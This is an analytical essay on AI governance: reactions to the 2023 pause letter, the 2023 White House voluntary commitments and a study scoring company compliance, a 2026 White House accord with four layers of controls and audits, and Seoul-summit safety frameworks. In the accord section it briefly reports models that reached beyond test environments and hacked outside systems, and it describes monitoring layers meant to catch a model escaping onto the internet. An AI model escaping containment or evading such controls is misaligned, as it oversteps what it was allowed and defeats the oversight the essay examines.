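Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed what followed: a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and worried voters. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that companies "have not paused" and that "if anything they have sped up". He counted Biden's executive order, the summit at Bletchley Park and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act as progress.

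The letter may not have caused the political response that followed it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians as well as the signatories, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act long before either appeared. The best evidence of the letter's influence comes from people who responded to it by name. On 17 April 2023, members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published their own letter, partly inspired by the institute's. They found the original "unnecessarily alarmist" but promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and called for a summit between the American and European presidents. The Parliament also sent the institute a formal reply, and the letter was cited at a US Senate hearing, as Hurst reported.

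Even in Europe, the letter reinforced an existing campaign. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, told Hurst that the institute had pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose models since the Commission proposed it. The executive order and the Bletchley summit are linked to the letter only by timing and the general mood. Marcus, who testified to the Senate that May, gave the letter "some credit" for the new attention to AI policy but pointed out that it had so far produced no binding rules in the United States.

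Surveys found broad support for a pause among Americans. In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. The wording favoured support, since the question began by mentioning the 1,000 technology leaders who had signed the letter and the "profound risks" they feared. Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults and included a short argument against a pause. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

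People did not hold these opinions strongly. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, people ranked AI fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed 28 surveys from that year and concluded that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. Politicians could therefore agree with the signatories and do nothing, at little political risk.

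The letter also probably changed few minds. Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with 55% in a January Monmouth University poll with very similar wording. The letter came out between the two polls, but so did GPT-4 and Microsoft's chatbot, and the pollsters used different methods. In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, another survey had already found 82% in favour of government regulation of AI.

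Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of the signatories for Communications of the ACM and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to hurry regulators or inform the public. The letter did reasonably well with regulators and the public, but Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought that it had backfired with developers, whom the institute needed to persuade. He accused its organisers of "virtue signaling" in an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*.

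No company adopted the pause and no government imposed it during the six months. The letter's secondary requests, such as watermarking and tracking computing power, had better prospects because legislators could take them up without asking anyone to pause training.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute's campaign produced a much shorter statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The AI Safety Newsletter described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

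Calling for a ban on superintelligence instead of a six-month pause removed two faults of the 2023 letter. The ban singles out no company's current product, so it doesn't give rivals time to catch up, and it would end when certain conditions are met rather than after an arbitrary period. But it is no easier to verify. A laboratory can calculate the compute in a training run in advance, but it may not know that a model is superintelligent until it has built and tested it. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree.

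In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in the race to superintelligence, well short of the prohibition the signatories wanted. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls but asked for "practical solutions".

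## The pledges made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, four months after the open letter called for a pause, seven AI companies made eight safety promises at the White House's request. The promises committed them to much less than a pause, and nine more companies joined later. In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a shorter document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both are joint pledges to a government, and neither sets penalties for companies that ignore it.

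### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign in any round.

The White House described the commitments in three pages. The first two concern the safety of products, the next two concern security, and the last four concern public trust. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

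1. test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, with attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, autonomous control of other systems, and risks to society and national security
2. share information with other companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous or unexpected abilities, and attempts to get round safeguards
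3. protect unreleased model weights with cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on which staff have access
4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI produced a recording, picture or video
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, which uses are appropriate, and what risks they pose to society
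7. carry out research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, protect children, and empower their trust and safety teams
8. build AI that helps with great challenges such as climate change and cancer, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A company either pays bounties for reported flaws or doesn't, but almost any company can claim to be "advancing privacy".

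The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, so every product already on sale was exempt. Its examples of the best available models were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Like the Future of Life Institute's letter, it used GPT-4's level as a boundary without explaining how to measure a model's power. It also left unclear whether the "current industry frontier" meant the frontier in July 2023 or at the time of each later release. If it meant the latter, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to test anything.

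Under that wording, most companies in the second round would have had almost no obligations, because they had no model close to GPT-4. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one, so even a company with modest models had duties whenever it improved on its previous best.

The companies said they would follow the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has not agreed on any such rules, so by their own terms the commitments have not expired at the federal level.

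### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one. They accepted only material that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model cards and safety policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search tool to help find documents, which they reviewed themselves.

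Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is not high for yes-or-no questions, because about half the final answers were yes and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers mainly blamed the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

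OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. No other company scored above 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

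The average was a little over half, but the researchers have published several figures for it, including 53% in the abstract of the preprint, 54% in the abstract of the conference paper, and 52% on the journal's web page. The individual scores add up to 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%. Adobe probably accounts for the 53.3% in the body of the paper. The list of results shows it at 36.7%, out of order among companies that scored more, and if its score were 50%, the average would be exactly 53.3%.

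The results differed more between commitments than the average suggests:

| Commitment | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for all the listed risks |
| Sharing information | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum for it; only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share with the government |
| Securing model weights | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
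| Reports from outsiders | 2 | Average 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
| Watermarks | 4 | Average 92%; 14 companies had full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | All 16 reported capabilities; all but Apple listed inappropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
| Society's challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

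The high score for watermarks is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to eight companies that made no models that produce sound or pictures, and so had nothing to watermark. Without the 32 points these companies received, the average for all commitments falls to 49%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on watermarks.

For example, OpenAI scored 66.7% for securing model weights because it earned points on two of the commitment's three indicators. It earned the point for cybersecurity by publishing a description of a secure environment for its research, and the point for limiting weights to relevant staff by describing a procedure for controlling access. It received no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no public evidence of a programme to do so.

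Microsoft earned its two points in the same way. Anthropic also scored two, but it was the only company to describe an insider-risk programme. Eleven companies scored nothing. Amazon and Google must have scored one point each, because they were above zero and below the three leaders. The total is 8 points out of 48, or 17%, as the abstracts state. The body of the paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the company scores.

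### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have kept its promise without writing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required publication. They defend their approach by pointing out that the companies had made the pledges in public and had spoken in favour of transparency.

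Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account would help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said something without giving much away. A company may also lack the right to publish what it has shared with a government or a competitor. Some commitments hardly applied to the companies that signed them, since several of the 16 mostly did not develop large models and had few weights to guard.

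Missing evidence counts more heavily against companies on other promises. A bounty programme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company with no public programme probably has none. Eight companies scored zero on this promise. On public reporting, a company that doesn't publish has failed to do what it promised. OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points on its reporting of its model's limitations and appropriate uses, so by the researchers' criteria it had not fully kept that part of the pledge.

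The method can also give companies too much credit. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation. Google's point for empowering its safety teams is based on published documents about assessments before launch. The researchers excluded press reports, so reports that a manager overruled reviewers before the launch of Bard would not have counted against Google even if they had come after the pledge.

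On the first anniversary of the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked each of the first seven signatories what it had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, outside reports and public reporting. The two assessments largely agree despite using different evidence, which makes the pattern more credible than any single score.

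Neither assessment shows that the pledges changed what companies did. All the companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 44%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments from the start. Measuring the effect of the pledges would have required scoring the same companies before they signed.

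Wang and colleagues proposed that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, apply to the kinds of companies that can carry them out, and require companies to publish evidence, for example in a report six months after signing.

### After January 2025

The researchers stopped collecting evidence three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so their scores cannot show whether companies took the pledges less seriously afterwards. When Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, he did not change the companies' pledges. The Biden administration had said in 2023 that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it had set up no procedure for monitoring them. The Trump administration had little reason to continue the reminders.

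By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the commitments, without an announcement, from the part of its website about its safety work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in AI companies' policies, noticed the deletion, and TechCrunch reported it. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the pledges and that its website still described what it was doing to meet them. It said it would add a section showing where its work matched the commitments, to avoid confusion.

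Anthropic quietly removed a list of its promises but did not revise the promises themselves, which were in a joint document it could not edit. When asked, it reaffirmed them. The episode still exposed a weakness of joint pledges. Once the White House lost interest, the companies' own web pages were the main public reminder of the commitments, and a company could take its page down at any time.

Anthropic removed the list about six weeks after both the release of R1 and the change of president, and did not give a reason. R1 is the less likely cause, since removing a web page does not help a company build models faster or more cheaply. A more plausible reason is that Anthropic wanted to avoid association with Biden's AI policy. However, it left online another set of pledges from Biden's time, on sexual images made with AI, although the new administration also favoured action on that problem.

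The White House returned to voluntary agreements in 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials there in early August and agreed on a new framework, which the government kept confidential. The framework supported an executive order of 2 June and dealt with government reviews of frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The 2023 commitments had been hard to check because companies disclosed too little about their conduct, but outsiders could at least read them, which they could not do with the August framework.

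### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the company heads signed the Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026, and Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. "Super intelligence" in the Accord is only Trump's new name for AI, so the Accord is not limited to the future systems that the Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit. In an executive order signed the same day as the Accord, Trump told federal agencies to use the new name.

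The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign this time.

The immediate cause of the 2026 Accord was a series of security incidents, not a rival's new model. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links it to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. Several company heads had also suggested slowing frontier development, but none of the Accord's measures limits its speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

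The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a detailed account of the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company is supposed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
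2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test finds a way onto the internet, the controls should detect it. If they don't, the internal team should discover the gap, and if that team is careless or under pressure, the auditor should. The committee should stop managers from ignoring the auditor. Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before it, which is how banks and listed companies organise their financial controls.

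The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but that they would take the steps whether or not the law required them.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it. So in practice, "morally binding" means that a company that ignores the Accord risks its reputation and perhaps the president's favour. Losing his favour could hurt companies that sell to the government, but that risk depends on whether he cares about the breach.

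Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were complex. That is an argument against relying on inspectors, but the third layer depends on outsiders who can judge a company's controls. If harm occurred, Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with those responsible. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it would be a natural choice to pursue a company that advertised audits but never held them.

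David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the matter as largely settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two of the six signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, publicly called the Accord "a start" on the day they signed it. Amodei, who had argued more prominently than other company heads for slower development, said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion. Zuckerberg said the Accord was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

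Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, thought that self-regulation was the wrong approach altogether. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek objected to relying on morality as a means of regulation, calling "morality" perhaps the last word people associate with American boardrooms.

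The study of the 2023 pledges partly supports Pascal. Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products, such as describing what a model can do. They did worst on those that cost money or invited criticism, though the study could only measure what they disclosed. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer can fail in the same way if managers can overrule it.

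There is also a case for a voluntary pledge. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. Companies can try different methods under a voluntary pledge and change them as models improve. Congress had offered no quick alternative. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete and that agreement remained "elusive". But Trump also opposed federal legislation, so he was partly responsible for the deadlock that made the Accord look necessary.

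### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three rounds | 6 companies and the president |
| Models | More powerful than the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Frontier models |
| Timing | Mainly before public release | During training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems, risks to society | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that enter systems in unintended ways |
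| Checks by outsiders | Red-teaming, and bounties for reported flaws | An auditor or evaluator of the company's controls |
| Oversight inside the company | Empowered trust and safety teams | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee |
| Cooperation | Share information on risks with companies and governments | Meet regularly to update safety standards |
| Model weights | Cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders, limited access | Not among the four layers |
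| Watermarks | For sound and pictures | Not among the four layers |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limits, uses and risks | Not among the four layers |
| Social aims | Research on bias and privacy; work on climate, health and education | Not among the four layers |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | Whether or not a law requires the controls |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Accord is narrower than the 2023 pledges but stronger on oversight within the companies. In 2023 the companies promised to make products safe before releasing them, which does little about a model that escapes from a test and never goes on sale. The 2026 controls begin during training. The outside check is also more ambitious. A red-teamer might find that a particular model gives dangerous advice about viruses, whereas an auditor has to find out whether the company would have noticed the problem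 without outside help, and whether it would notice one in the next model. The 2023 text has no counterpart to the board committee.

The public can no longer check on the companies itself. Public reporting was the only 2023 commitment that required companies to tell outsiders anything. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The signatories wrote that the controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but people outside the company would have to take the results on trust. The Accord also drops the separate promise to protect model weights, the commitment for which companies had published the least evidence.

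The Accord adopts about one and a half of the three remedies that Wang and colleagues proposed. It is better targeted, since it mainly involves companies that train frontier models, and somewhat more precise, because a company either has an external auditor or doesn't. But words such as "robust", "empower" and "independent" leave much for the companies to interpret. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors on an independent committee would owe their seats to the person whose decisions they review. The Accord omits the third remedy, published evidence.

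The auditors may also lack independence. A company chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the work, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain business if auditors had to be accredited, but her question is still fair. Investors can rely on a financial audit partly because auditors follow common standards and answer to a regulator, and the Accord provides for neither.

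### First steps under the Accord

The Accord contained no dates. On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its leaders were the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency Trump had left out of his list.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).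 It also told companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The demand partly restores the 2023 promise to share information with governments, though the companies had not included it in the four layers.

On 3 December the task force met all six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the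 same January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. Anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the deadlines are voluntary, and none covers when the auditors must finish their work. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. A board committee that meets in January will therefore probably have no completed audit to review, and a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has judged whether its controls work.

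## The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the governments of Britain and South Korea that each would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks to a tolerable level. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the large companies published a framework around the deadline, but by mid-2026 four of them had weakened or dropped their promises to stop when risks were too high.

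### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came out on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), and Zhipu AI (China), now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

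The commitments have three parts, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes the main terms of each. In the first, on risk, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or how people would use it, but it had to be possible to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

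In the second part, on accountability, companies promised to make particular people responsible for safety and give them enough resources. In the third, they promised to be open about how they were carrying out the rest, to share more sensitive details with governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help an untrained person make a nerve agent, then finds in testing that its new model can do so. The company does not have to stop yet, because the Seoul threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, add filters and ask experts to try to bypass these safeguards. If the experts still obtain useful instructions, the company has to find better safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it also cannot protect the weights from theft,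 it should stop developing the model.

The companies choose the thresholds themselves, so a company could set one so high that no model would reach it. In other respects the promise was unusually firm. It made no exception for companies whose rivals were less careful. It also required each company to publish its framework by February 2025, so anyone could check whether the company had done at least that. The White House pledges of 2023 had no deadline.

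### Who met the deadline

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed this result:

| Published by March 2025 | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
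| A draft | xAI | None |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original sixteen companies therefore kept the promise to publish, at least in form. xAI had only a draft when the deadline passed and completed its framework on 20 August 2025, six months late. The six companies in the bottom row had still not published one when METR updated the list in December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

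The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline, checking whether each of the sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. It found that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies received an F, matching the number of original signatories that had no framework or draft for severe risks. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and The Midas Project found vague thresholds everywhere.

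R1's release did not stop companies from publishing safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had none when R1 came out, and all three had published one by March, even though they could have used the alarm over DeepSeek as an excuse to delay. The companies that published nothing had already had eight months to write a framework when R1 appeared, so R1 is a poor explanation for their failure.

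Publishing a document, however, delays no product and gives away no technology, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their first frameworks before R1. The Paris deadline showed which companies would do a modest amount of work to keep their word, but it did not test whether they would hold back a profitable model.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese pledge

DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024, a month before releasing R1, it and sixteen other companies signed a Chinese counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, explains that an industry alliance led the effort under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A think tank under the ministry announced the commitments.

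The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. Singer concluded from similar and sometimes identical wording that the drafters of the Chinese text had probably modelled it on the Seoul commitments. The Chinese signatories promised to test their models by attacking them, name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialist teams and tell the public about their models' limits and risks. They went further than the Seoul signatories on data and infrastructure security, and they promised safety measures for open-source projects, which matter greatly for a company that releases its model weights.

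The two texts differ most on whether companies commit to holding back a model that is too risky. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches one. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", but it doesn't include a promise to withhold a model that exceeds them. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to encourage AI to help the economy and saw red lines as too restrictive.

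The Chinese pledge could still influence companies more in practice than the Seoul one. Chinese companies have closer ties to the government, and the same alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat the pledge as advance notice of a law. American companies had no such reason to take the Seoul text seriously in early 2025.

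DeepSeek had not promised a safety framework, and it had published none by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. It had promised to disclose how it governs safety, but the institute's reviewers found little to assess. DeepSeek warned in the R1 paper that users could undo the model's protections, but outsiders can't tell from that warning what the company would do if a future model proved dangerous.

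DeepSeek's lack of a safety framework is weaker evidence of carelessness than the same lack would be at an American company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that its criteria reward self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law. Still, without a framework, foreigners who can download DeepSeek's models but have no access to its regulators have little basis for judging how the company manages risk.

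Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the summit, but neither had published a framework by the end of the year.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from established risk management methods in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, for example, is whether a company has an executive whose job is to manage risk. They gave each framework a percentage on each criterion and published the quotations behind all 780 scores.

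Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the researchers compared a very young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. They therefore also calculated that a company copying the best existing framework on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median, so most companies could score much higher using only what is already in other companies' frameworks.

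Companies scored worst on defining how much risk they would accept, an important part of the Seoul promise. None scored as high as 25%. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On major steps such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause can release almost any model without breaking its own rules.

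Companies outside the leading group had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, promised annual outside audits of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from these companies, or that a company may find it easier to write a demanding rule if it is unlikely to build a model to which the rule applies. The study measures only what companies wrote, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

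### How xAI, Google and Meta changed their frameworks

Stelling and colleagues also compared two versions of xAI's framework. In the February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack the safeguards on its models. It dropped that commitment from the final August version and wrote only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. Reading a company's report is a much weaker check than trying to break its safeguards, so xAI's final framework is weaker than its draft.

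Unlike most frameworks, the August version of xAI's framework defines catastrophe numerically. The definition covers attacks that use weapons of mass destruction or target critical infrastructure and carry a real risk of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the framework describes no procedure for using test results to decide whether to release a model, and xAI wrote that the benefits of releasing one "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI names nobody who must act on them.

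Google DeepMind's framework has become more thorough. Its first version, from 2024, left much of the work for later. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objected that Google might plan its safeguards only after a model had reached a dangerous level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, recommends a level of security for each "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold. Google recommends a moderate level for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a much higher one for a model that could automate AI research, because a thief could use that model to build still better ones.

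Google also added early-warning thresholds just below the critical ones, to give itself time to prepare. When a model reaches a critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework now covers manipulation and some uses of models inside the company. Many of these additions clarify what Google is worried about and how it plans to respond.

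Google's safety framework has become less clear about when the company would pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Google has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions. Version 3.1 still allows release outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, so Google can block a launch under its own rules. But it doesn't identify who makes that decision, whereas version 2, from February 2025, named councils that might review the response to a dangerous model. The institute also found no provision for an audit.

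Stelling and colleagues found that two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, revised their frameworks during the study, and that some of the revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They add that a company can simplify its public text while improving its internal practice. A company that wants credit for such an improvement can still describe it. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

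Meta revised its framework in July 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and explains more fully how Meta models these threats. It sorts AI models into three levels of risk: moderate or lower, high, and critical. Meta's reviewers classify a model as high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. They classify it as critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the setting where it plans to offer the model.

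One route to Meta's critical category requires that a model "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model would arguably no longer meet that condition. Meta also keeps its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons secret. There are good reasons not to publish the details of such tests, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the Seoul signatories had promised they would be able to do.

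The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Meta, too, had retreated from its commitments to pause. Under its new framework, Meta's chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk can require more tests or safeguards, or approve a release. The board oversees compliance, but the framework does not give it specific power over decisions to develop or deploy a model.

### Competitor clauses

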